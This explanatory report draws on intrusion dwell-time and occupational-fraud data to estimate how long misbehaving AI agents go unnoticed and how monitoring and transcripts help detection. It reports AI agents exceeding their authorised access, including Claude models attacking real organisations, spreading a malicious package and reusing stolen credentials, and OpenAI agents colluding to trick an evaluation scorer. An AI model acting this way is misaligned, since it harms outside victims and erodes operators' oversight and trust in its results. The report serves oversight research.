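# How long will misbehaving AI agents go unnoticed? Lessons from intrusion dwell-time data

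## What does it mean for an AI agent to go unnoticed?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a task in ordinary language and works through it, choosing its actions as it goes. Agents sometimes do things that the people running them have not authorised, and those people do not always find out immediately. *Detection latency* is the time between an agent's first unauthorised act and the moment the responsible people understand that it is misbehaving. Few agent incidents have published timelines, so there is little direct evidence of how long it lasts.

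Computer security has a much longer record of a similar quantity. Firms that investigate break-ins measure *dwell time*, the time from the start of an intrusion to when the victim learns of it, however it learns. Mandiant, an investigation firm owned by Google, has published an annual report on its cases for 17 years (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Such figures give a starting point for forecasts about agents, provided the two intervals measure the same thing, which depends on what "noticed" means.

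### What an agent can reach, and what records it leaves

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding, also called a harness, runs a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches external market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. The language model determines the order and number of those steps while the task is running.

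Misbehavior is harder to detect in an AI agent because the agent can choose how to do its job. If an ordinary script opens a payroll file it has never opened before, something is wrong with it, but an agent that does the same may just have found another way to do its job.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Some edit files and run terminal commands, browser agents click and type on web pages, and many business agents update customer records. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting a model to outside tools, and six support a protocol for exchanging messages with other agents. An agent that finds a password or key in a file can also get into systems nobody meant it to use. Six of the 30 can start work when triggered by an event such as an incoming email, with no person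 involved while the task runs.

A human intruder leaves login entries and altered files. An agent can leave those and also a *transcript*, the recorded reasoning, messages and tool calls of its run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records. The fullest records contain the prompts, the inputs and results of every tool call, timestamps, messages between agents, any reasoning the model put into words, and the permissions in force. According to the review, even detailed logs are not always sufficient evidence. For instance, a log with every tool call but no permissions shows that an agent opened a file, but not whether it was allowed to.

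Many users see far less than this. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents. Twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. These counts come from public documentation, and a developer may keep fuller logs than its customers see. But someone still has to read those logs or set up a *monitor*, an automated system (often another model) that checks transcripts or actions and flags suspicious ones.

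Records also expire. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that the usual 90 days of log retention is too short to establish how the longest-staying intruders got in. Similarly, if an agent were discovered late, investigators would be unable to date its first unauthorised act if the transcript had already been deleted.

### What counts as misbehaviour

*Agent misbehaviour* means an AI agent doing something that its *operator*, the organisation running the agent, did not authorise. This applies whether or not the agent hides the action or understands that it is unauthorised.

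The clearest case is deliberate rule-breaking. For example, an agent whose instructions forbid it to open the payroll system mentions the prohibition in its reasoning text, then opens the system anyway.

An agent that wrongly believes its actions are allowed can look the same from outside as one that misbehaves knowingly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

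An agent can also cheat by getting the score without doing the work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, studied the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged around the time of their July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of these messages were about ways to trick the automated scorer that judged the agents' solutions, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

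Anthropic's experience is a good reason not to limit the definition to agents that know they are breaking a rule. In July the company wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic (2026) later took that back, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its researchers had rerun the transcript of another model, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points, with clearer evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous.

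If the developer, with the full transcripts and weeks of analysis, had trouble establishing what the model took to be true, a security team on the day of an alert has little chance. Whether the operator authorised the act is something the team can usually check. (Only usually: none of the prompts in those tests stated which systems were in scope.)

When a criminal directs an agent to break into a bank, the agent is doing what its operator wants, so the break-in belongs with human intrusions. NIST draws a similar line. Its request covers uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives, but excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Hijacking is harder to classify because an outsider causes the agent's behaviour, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. It still counts as misbehaviour because the operator did not authorise it.

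### Four answers to "how long?"

Mandiant's dwell time counts the days an attacker is present in a target's environment before detection, as ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) explains. Detection sounds like an instant. In practice it spreads out, and at least four moments could serve as the end point:

- *First signal*: the first alert, complaint or log entry that a person or system could have acted on.
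- *Recognition*: the moment responsible people understand that an agent is misbehaving.
- *Attribution*: the moment investigators tie the activity to a particular agent and its operator.
- *Containment*: the moment the agent can no longer continue.

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company hires a contractor whose agents match supplier invoices to payments. On 2 March one of these agents cannot find a bank reference. It comes across a database password in a shared folder and uses it to copy records from the payroll system, which it has no permission to open. It copies payroll records again every night afterwards.

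On 3 March the database software raises an alert about a login from an unfamiliar machine. An analyst assumes the login is for maintenance and closes the alert. On 11 March a payroll clerk asks why someone is exporting the whole staff table at two in the morning. The security team checks the logs and finds that an AI agent is doing it. The contractor runs forty agents through one account, so it takes until 14 March to identify which one is responsible. Meanwhile, the company hesitates to cancel the password because its own payment run depends on it. On 15 March the contractor shuts the agent down and the company changes the password.

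| Moment | Date | Days since first unauthorised act |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 3 March | 1 |
| Recognition | 11 March | 9 |
| Attribution | 14 March | 12 |
| Containment | 15 March | 13 |

So the company could honestly report 1, 9, 12 or 13 days for the same incident. The detection latency is 9 days, the time until someone recognized the incident. Measuring to the first signal would count an alert that nobody understood as detection, and measuring to containment would include response time. The first signal is still worth recording because it shows that the eight-day delay before recognition came from a misread alert, not a missing one.

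Security practice already allows for that gap. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, note that analysts often need to do more work before they can tell whether an adverse event is an incident. Their definition of an incident includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so the invoice agent's behavior would count even though no outsider broke in.

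The moments need not come in this order. A company can stop an agent by cancelling a password before anyone knows whose agent it was. Attribution may be especially slow for an outside victim. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website owner can check, while 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Containment can also be difficult, because 4 of the 30 run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once.

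Public disclosure comes later still and is a poor substitute for any of the four. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so counting to publication would add six days to an interval of roughly three months. In a fast case, the delay before publication can be a much larger share of the total. OpenAI had its alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

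### Typical cases and worst cases

Even with an agreed end point, a set of incidents has no single "usual" length. Suppose eleven incidents lasted 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 14, 21, 60, 120 and 400 days. The *median* is the middle value, 10 days. The *mean* is the total divided by eleven, about 58 days, and eight of the incidents were shorter than that. The *90th percentile*, which about nine in ten incidents do not exceed, is 120 days. If the longest incident had lasted 800 days instead of 400, the mean would rise to about 95 days, but the median would still be 10.

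A median therefore carries almost no information about the worst cases. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, yet intrusions using one stealthy backdoor averaged 393 days. Figures from different publishers are also hard to compare. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The gap between 183 days and Mandiant's 14 is no evidence that either figure is wrong, because one is a mean, the other is a median, and they describe different collections of breaches.

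The long cases matter more as incidents multiply. If one incident in ten lasts more than 120 days, an operator with a single incident will probably not see one that long, but an operator with twenty should expect two and, if the incidents are independent, has about an 88% chance of at least one.

### Who finds out, and what the delay costs

A *detection channel* is the means by which an incident is first discovered, such as a security alert, a monitor, a user or an outside victim. Mandiant sorts its cases by who revealed the incident. *Internal detection* means the affected organisation discovered it. *External notification* means an outside party, such as the police or another company, reported it. *Adversary notification* means the attacker announced it, usually with a ransom demand.

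These categories fit agents imperfectly, because the operator and the victim may be different organisations. Anthropic found its three incidents through a *retrospective review*, a later search of stored transcripts for incidents missed at the time. This was internal detection for Anthropic, the operator, but external notification for the two victims it managed to reach, which had noticed nothing. Any count of internal detections therefore has to specify whether it means detection by the operator or by the victim. Adversary notification may hardly apply, since an agent that is not extorting anyone would not send a ransom note.

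Detection time matters because harm can build up until somebody intervenes. Human-era breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This is a correlation, and it may arise because large breaches take longer to clear up.

An agent can cause harm directly because it executes actions itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person follows it. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, the need for fast detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Deleting records or sending money is hard to undo, while errors in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, do little harm. An agent that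 chooses its tools freely and keeps its memory between sessions can turn one error into many.

The measure therefore has to include how much the agent can do in a day as well as the number of days. An agent that makes one unauthorised change every ten minutes has made 144 after one day and 1,296 after nine. If a single action cannot be undone, even very quick detection may come too late. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner. The model used credentials taken from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.

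## How long do human intruders stay hidden, and who finds them?

Victims of the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 took a median of 14 days to learn of the intruder, up from 11 days in 2024. Both figures come from the firm's latest annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on the 2025 attacks.

The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of those cases. An outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives the equivalent shares for 2024 and the median dwell time for each type of discovery.

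| Who revealed the intrusion | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of cases, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 43% | 10 days |
| An outside party | 34% | 43% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 days |

CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives 2025 medians of 9 days for internal detection and 25 days for external notification. It is unclear whether the 25 days includes cases in which the attacker announced the intrusion. Mandiant sometimes counts those cases as external, which makes the 2024 external median 11 days instead of 26. The overall median rose to 14 days in 2025, which fits this wider count better. On the narrower count, both medians fell by a day and a larger share of cases was detected internally, so the overall median should have fallen. The rise suggests that attackers took much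 longer to announce themselves than they had in 2024.

Outsiders mostly reveal intrusions that the victim has already missed, and those tend to be long. If a victim catches an intruder on the second day, the police can't report that intruder on the fortieth. The gap between 9 and 25 days therefore does not show that outsiders are slow.

Individual cases vary far more than the medians do. Mandiant sorts its investigations into bands:

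| Dwell time | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15.0% | 45.1% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| 31 days to six months | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| Six months to a year | 13.0% | 5.9% |
| One to five years | 18.0% | 7.0% |
| Five years or more | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In 2024, nearly half the intruders were discovered within a week, but about 13% stayed hidden for more than six months. In 2025, the share discovered within a week fell slightly, and more intruders stayed hidden for between one week and six months.

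### Ransomware and espionage

Much of this variation depends on what the intruder wants. Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, so they have to reveal themselves to collect. In Mandiant's ransomware cases from 2025, the attacker revealed the intrusion 44% of the time, the victim discovered it 41% of the time, and an outside party did so 15% of the time. The 41% may overstate how well victims detect intrusions, since it could count cases where an employee found the files locked before anyone read the ransom note.

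Ransomware accounts for less than half of the announcements by attackers. It made up 13% of the 2025 investigations, according to CSO Online, and attackers announced themselves in 44% of those ransomware cases. That is about 6% of all cases, while attackers announced themselves in 14% of all cases. The rest of the announcements probably come from criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. They can wait before making contact because copying files doesn't disrupt the victim's systems. In one campaign that Mandiant describes, attackers broke into companies' Oracle business software in August 2025 and sent the extortion emails in September.

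Spies have no reason to contact their victims. Mandiant's espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did its cases of North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false identities.

A misbehaving AI agent has no ransom to collect, and it may not hide as spies do, particularly if it has misunderstood its permissions. The 122-day figure is therefore a poor direct estimate for agents, but it shows how long an intruder can last when its goal doesn't require it to be noticed.

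### Devices that run no security software

The longest stays that Mandiant singles out for 2025 involved BRICKSTORM, a *backdoor*, which is hidden software that lets an intruder come back at will. Those cases averaged 393 days. (This is a mean, so the typical case may have been shorter.)

Many companies monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each laptop and server, records what programs do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Routers, VPN gateways and other devices at the edge of a network generally cannot run it, and neither can many *hypervisors*, the systems that let one physical machine host many virtual servers.

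Intruders who use BRICKSTORM install it on these devices, and Kutscher gives several reasons why they then last so long. They often arrive before the manufacturer has fixed the flaw they use. On average, exploitation in the 2025 data began an estimated seven days before the fix came out, so even a company that updates promptly can be too late. The intruders can gather a good deal from the device without touching the laptops and servers where EDR might detect them. The backdoor routinely survives a restart and even a clean-up, and the devices have so little storage that investigators find few traces on them. When such intruders do move further into the network, they tend to use valid passwords and ordinary administration tools, which look like maintenance.

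Short log retention makes long intrusions harder to investigate. Suppose a company keeps its logs for the usual 90 days and discovers an intruder on day 393 of the intrusion. Its logs go back only to day 303, so it has lost the record of the first ten months, including the break-in. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst about what the intruder took, and tell its customers so.

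Smaller organisations can have logs that go back much less than 90 days. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an annual review of the British security firm's own cases, found that problems with log retention had doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that by default keep records for only seven days, and in some cases only 24 hours. Investigators also found unprotected systems in 29% of cases.

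The underlying problem is *coverage*, the share of activity that a detection channel observes. Doubling EDR's accuracy would not help detect an intruder on a router that cannot run EDR. Similarly, reading the transcripts of an AI agent's coding sessions more carefully would not help its operator detect misbehavior in a browser if the operator keeps no record of what the agent does there.

### From 416 days to 14

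Mandiant has published statistics on its investigations since 2010, and its figures for the median time intruders stayed hidden begin with 2011. The median for 2011 was well over a year, and victims learned of 94% of the intrusions from outsiders.

| Year | Median, all cases | Median, victim found it | Median, others revealed it | Share found by victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | – | – | 6% |
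| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |

"Others" here includes attackers. The years are approximate. The 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*, and the next figure covers 15 months. Mandiant called the 2024 rise the first since its reports began, but its table shows a small earlier rise, from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017.

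When the median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24 in 2020, Mandiant credited both better detection and a surge in ransomware and extortion, according to Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report* (2021). The surge could have lowered the median even if defenders had not improved, because intruders who demand a ransom reveal themselves.

There is good evidence that detection improved. The median had already fallen from 416 days to 78 by 2018, before the surge that Mandiant cited. Part of the early fall probably came from victims finding more of the intrusions themselves, since the share they found rose from 6% in 2011 to 47% in 2015 and those cases were much shorter. That share was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2015, so it cannot explain the later improvement. Victims got faster at finding intrusions over that period, and the median for the cases they found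 themselves dropped from 56 days to 10.

Ransomware clearly affected dwell times in 2020. In the Americas, the median dwell time fell from 60 days to 17, and more than 27% of the investigations involved ransomware, according to Vumetric's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021). Those ransomware cases had a median of three days and made up 41% of the cases that ended within two weeks. In Europe and Asia-Pacific, however, the medians rose that year. Security MEA reports that Mandiant attributed this partly to a larger number of intrusions that had lasted more than three years.

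Ransomware alone cannot account for the fall in median dwell time since 2018, according to a rough test using Mandiant's figures. Ransomware made up 21% of cases in 2024. If we assume that all of these lasted a week or less, which exaggerates their effect, removing them leaves 79 of every 100 cases. About 24 of those lasted a week or less and 18 more lasted 8 to 30 days. Those 42 cases are more than half of the 79, so the median is still under a month. In 2018 it was 78 days with ransomware included.

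Broader forms of extortion might account for more of it. Financially motivated intrusions of all kinds made up 35% of the 2024 cases. If all of them had lasted a week or less, removing them would leave 28 of 65 cases under a month, and the median would be between one and six months. That assumption is much less plausible here, because data thieves can wait weeks before making a demand, but the test does not rule out a large role for extortion.

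A third explanation is that outsiders now give more warnings. Reed (2023) reports that Mandiant saw the 2022 median of 16 days as evidence of the value of partnerships and shared information. The share of cases that outsiders or attackers revealed rose that year from 47% to 63%. More warnings can shorten the median if they end intrusions that would otherwise have run for years, but not if they merely replace quicker discoveries by the victim.

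The stronger evidence is that warnings from outsiders come sooner. The median dwell time for intrusions that outsiders revealed fell from 184 days in 2018 to 11 in 2024. Cases revealed by ransom notes account for some of that drop, but without those cases the 2024 median is 26 days, about a seventh of the 2018 level.

Attackers have also become faster, which shortens dwell time even if defenders don't improve. An intruder who steals data on the third day gives the victim something to notice that day. Sophos measured how long intruders took to go after Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and passwords on many company networks. The median was 3.4 hours, 70% faster than the year before. The time from that attempt to detection rose by 16%, so Sophos's customers had become slower to notice intruders when measured from this step instead of from the break-in.

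Data theft in the Sophos cases happened about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. Many of these intruders seem to have been detected because of the damage, or something they did around the same time, rather than because anyone noticed them arrive. Dwell time in such cases partly measures how long the attacker waits before doing something conspicuous. An agent that never does anything conspicuous could stay hidden much longer under the same defences.

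Faster detection by victims and outsiders probably explains most of the fall up to 2018, while ransomware and hurried attackers explain a good part of the steep drop after that. The rise in 2025 fits this account. Victims found more of the intrusions themselves, which should have lowered the median, but the mix of intruders changed. Ransomware fell from 21% of cases to 13%. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the *threat clusters* that Mandiant observed (sets of activity that it tracks as one actor), which is a share of actors rather than cases. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. A change in the mix of intruders can therefore raise the median even when the typical defender has improved.

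### Why other datasets give 3, 7 or 183 days

Other firms' figures range from well below Mandiant's to far above it. Sophos reports the shortest time, followed by Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) quotes Unit 42's medians. IBM's figure, reported by SecureWorld, is by far the longest.

| Publisher | Cases | What it reports | Latest figure |
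|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 attacks, mostly on organisations with under 1,000 staff | Median dwell time | 3 days |
| Unit 42 | Its investigations in 2024 | Median dwell time | 7 days |
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | Median dwell time | 14 days |
| IBM | Data breaches in its 2026 report | Mean time to identify | 183 days |

Sophos' figure is low mainly because 69% of its 661 cases came from customers of its managed detection and response service, whose systems it was already monitoring. The median dwell time in those cases was 2 days. The other 31% came from its incident response teams, which investigate after a customer asks for help. The median for those cases was 5 days, or 6 excluding ransomware. Monitoring probably accounts for some of the difference, but companies that pay for it may also be better defended in other ways.

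The mix of cases can change the headline median even when intruders are found no faster or slower. A year earlier, Sophos' median had dropped from four days to two because the firm had started to include the monitored customers, as SecurityBrief UK noted. In the latest report, the combined median rose from two days to three, even though the incident response cases had improved from seven days to five. Neither change in the combined median describes what happened to the companies that called for help.

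Unit 42's median dwell time fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 and then to 7 in 2024. Mandiant's fell from 21 to 11 over the same period. The two firms have different clients but saw roughly the same decline, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Mandiant's cases. It could still reflect a change in the attackers, since both firms probably dealt with the same ransomware gangs.

IBM's figure looks very different. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the total as 247 days, six more than the year before, but that includes the time the victim takes to contain the breach. The part comparable to dwell time is the 183 days to identify it, which is a mean rather than a median.

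Mandiant's bands for 2024 allow a rough estimate of the mean. It would be about 54 days if every case had lasted only the minimum for its band, counting those of a week or less as zero. It would be about 130 days if every case had fallen in the middle of its band, counting the longest group as exactly five years. The median for the same cases was 11 days. So the choice of average accounts for a large part of the gap between IBM and Mandiant. The rest may come from differences in the breaches each firm covers, or from the crudeness of the estimate.

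Mandiant's caseload may also include unusually few short intrusions. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from police forces, insurers, law firms and forensic companies, found ransomware in 48% of breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, compared with Mandiant's 13% for 2025. The two firms count different kinds of events, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 14 days is too long for a typical breached company. Sophos' much lower figure for small organisations suggests the same. However, 14 days is probably too short for intruders that never send a ransom note.

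## How long do insiders with valid access go unnoticed?

*Insiders*, such as employees and contractors, already have accounts that the organisation issued, so they don't have to break in. The same is true of most AI agents. Both also do legitimate work with these accounts, so an unauthorised act is one among thousands of legitimate ones.

People who abuse their privileges are "simply logging on", as Verizon puts it, so an organisation that watches only for outside attackers can miss them. Mishandled data accounted for 82% of misuse breaches in Verizon's figures for government bodies, which suggests that much insider misuse isn't theft. The category includes sending information through unauthorised channels and taking convenient workarounds that put data at risk. The invoice agent took a workaround of this kind when it used a stray database password.

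### Why misuse looks like work

An outside intruder has no right to log in, so any login by one is a violation that can trigger a security alert. A payroll clerk who opens payroll records to sell them triggers no such alert, because the clerk opens the same records every day for work.

The alternative is to learn what each person normally does and look for departures. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult on a large scale. People's normal work changes over time, so analysts who understand the organisation have to keep adjusting the model of normal behaviour. A model trained on one company's staff rarely suits another company. Telling misuse from unusual but legitimate work also requires knowing the person's role, the current task and the data involved. Existing systems do this so badly that they produce far more false alarms than analysts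 can review.

False alarms delay detection even when a monitoring system flags the right person. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and one of them is stealing. Each week the system flags 1% of the honest staff, about 20 people, and has a 50% chance of flagging the thief. If analysts investigate everyone flagged and always reach the right answer, they catch the thief after two weeks on average. If they have time for only five investigations a week and choose them at random, their chance of catching the thief in a given week falls to about 12%, and the average wait rises to more than eight weeks.

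Normal work may be even harder to define for an agent, because its behavior can change suddenly when the operator switches to a new model or gives it another tool. But a reviewer can usually compare an agent's written task with a transcript of what it did, and few employers have similar records for a payroll clerk.

### North Korean workers under false names

Malicious insiders were behind about 6% of the 2025 intrusions whose origin Mandiant could identify. The firm's insider cases are mostly North Korean IT workers, who work remotely and earn money for the regime. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as that of spies, and Kutscher says several stayed for more than a year.

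These workers often do the job well. Some victims told Microsoft that the impostors were among their most talented employees, according to its report *Jasper Sleet* (Microsoft's name for the group). Between 2020 and 2022, the US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly employed such workers. Known infiltrations then rose by 220% in a year, according to Gerut (2025), *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*. Employers may also have been looking harder.

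The signs that expose these workers mostly concern their identity and location. A new hire installs remote-access software as soon as the company laptop arrives, connects through a VPN that hides their real location, and always gives a reason for keeping the camera off. An employee who supposedly lives in the United States signs in from China or Russia. Microsoft uses software to flag accounts that show signs like these. Its analysts review the accounts, and Microsoft then warns the employer, so in these cases the employer learns from an outsider.

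One clue is rarely enough to expose an insider. In a case CSO describes, a suspected North Korean hire signed in from a device the employer did not manage, through a VPN service that such workers often use. Investigators became alarmed when they matched those details with intelligence about the group.

A hire who breaks an obvious rule can be much easier to catch. In July 2024, the security firm KnowBe4 detected unusual activity on a new software engineer's account, according to ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. The engineer manipulated session history files and ran unauthorised software. KnowBe4 quickly isolated the device and lost no data.

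The 122 days are an imperfect guide to agents for two reasons. First, an agent normally runs under its own identity and from the expected servers, so most of the clues that expose these workers would be missing, which could make it harder to find. Second, a false hire's dwell time presumably includes weeks of ordinary work before any theft, which an agent's detection latency would exclude. If an agent worked properly for 100 days, misbehaved on day 101 and was discovered on day 122, its latency would be 21 days.

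### Workplace fraud typically lasts a year

The largest collection of insider cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years.

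| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Police | 2% | 24 months |

Frauds first detected by automated monitoring have one of the shortest durations but make up very few of the cases, even though about 49% of the victim organisations had proactive data monitoring. If every automated detection happened at one of those organisations, monitoring was still the first to detect only about one in sixteen of their frauds. It may do better than this suggests, since a fraud that it stops in the first week may be too small to appear in the survey.

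Frauds lasted a median of 9 months in organisations with data monitoring and 16 months in those without it. Monitoring directly revealed too few frauds to explain a gap that large. It might also give auditors useful leads, or the organisations that buy it might be more careful in general. Monitoring is much more common in organisations with at least 100 employees (58%) than in smaller ones (17%), and so is every other control that ACFE asked about.

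Frauds by more senior people also lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners or executives. This may be partly because senior people can often overrule the checks on their own work. If so, an agent's permissions are likely to affect how long it goes unnoticed, especially if it can approve its own payments or change the records that others would use to check it.

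The twelve-month fraud figure is not directly comparable with Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, because the two counts start at different points. Fraud examiners count from the first act of a scheme, perhaps a single padded expense claim, which accounting records often survive long enough to date. Breach investigators can only count from the earliest trace of the intruder that survives in the logs, which makes their figures shorter relative to the fraud figures. The fraud examiners' starting point is the closer match for detection latency.

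ACFE's choice of cases probably raises the figure too. It asked each examiner for the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and longer frauds tend to be larger. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Mandiant's North Korean cases come from the same investigators as its other cases, yet they lasted almost nine times as long as its median intrusion. Insiders who keep doing their jobs seem to stay hidden longer than most outside intruders.

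### A trader who had an answer for every alert

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, began placing unauthorised bets on share prices in 2005 and hid them behind fictitious trades. The bank discovered the bets in January 2008, more than two years later. By then his positions were worth about €50 billion, and closing them cost the bank €4.9 billion.

Control staff had noticed an implausibly large exposure to one broker. Kerviel said the trades were really with another large bank. When Société Générale asked, that bank did not recognise them, and Société Générale uncovered the scheme over a weekend.

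The bank's inquiry later counted more than 70 earlier alerts about Kerviel's trading. Staff followed up many of them, but they tended to accept his explanation or let him correct the trade in question. The first alert therefore came long before the bank recognised the problem, and more alerts of the same kind might not have helped. The bank finally caught him by checking his explanations against a record he did not control. Operators could do the same with an agent by comparing its report of a task with the logs of the systems it used.

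Kerviel later told investigators that his managers should have been suspicious because he took only four days' holiday in 2007. Many banks require traders to take leave so that somebody else runs their positions for a while. In the ACFE data, frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations with job rotation or mandatory holidays and 12 months at those without. This is only a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that a replacement may notice invoices or trades that make no sense.

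An operator can replace an agent far more easily than a bank can replace a trader. The operator could regularly give the same task to a different agent and investigate any large difference in what they do. This would work less well if both agents ran on the same model, since they might take the same unauthorised shortcut.

### What could take the place of colleagues?

Tips reveal nearly three times as many frauds as any other channel, and employees provide 55% of the tips. Employees' tips therefore account for about 24% of all the cases, or up to 30% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee. This makes them the largest single source of discoveries, though most frauds are discovered in other ways.

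Colleagues can notice warning signs that have nothing to do with the accounts. In 84% of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). These figures overstate how useful the signs are, because examiners reported them after they knew who was guilty, and ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees. AI agents also wouldn't show either of these two signs, because they have no personal finances.

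Some of the people who report human fraud could also notice a misbehaving agent. Customers provided 21% of the tips and vendors 11%, and both would still see a wrong invoice or a missing payment if an agent caused it. Staff who use an agent's output may also report problems. But none of these people would see the misbehavior of an agent whose output goes only to other software, or of one that does its assigned task perfectly while also copying records it should not have.

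Other agents are the closest equivalent to colleagues, and an operator could instruct them to report anything suspicious. This may not be reliable, because agents that work together could also misbehave together, like the OpenAI agents that exchanged messages about tricking their scorer. Among humans, collusion is common but doesn't seem to delay discovery. About half of the frauds involved two or more people, and the median duration was 12 months whether one person took part or several. Perhaps each extra participant makes the fraud easier to hide but also adds someone who might talk. Agents may be less likely to report one another, although an operator that stores their messages can read them later.

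An agent's transcript may be a better substitute for a colleague than another agent would be. The perpetrators tried to conceal all but 11% of the frauds, most often by creating false documents. An agent that misunderstands its permissions has no reason to hide anything, so its transcript may describe the unauthorised act in plain words. However, someone has to read the transcript to find it, while a colleague who sees something odd may bring it up without being asked.

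Agents also work much faster than people, so it is hard to apply durations in months to them. Expense fraud lasted a median of 18 months, long enough for an employee who padded one claim a month to submit 18 false claims. An agent making one unauthorised change every ten minutes would make 18 in three hours. The agent should be discovered far sooner than the employee if discovery depends on the number of suspicious acts, but it will go unnoticed for just as long if discovery depends on when somebody next checks, for example at a quarterly audit.

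## What do dwell-time figures leave out?

Mandiant's median of 14 days covers only intrusions that somebody discovered, that led the victim to hire Mandiant, and that left enough evidence for investigators to date the break-in. The median for all intrusions could be much longer or much shorter.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

An intrusion that the victim never discovers has no end date, so it doesn't appear in dwell-time statistics. Some intruders leave before anyone looks for them. Sophos investigators often find that an intruder entered quietly, copied data and left without contacting the victim.

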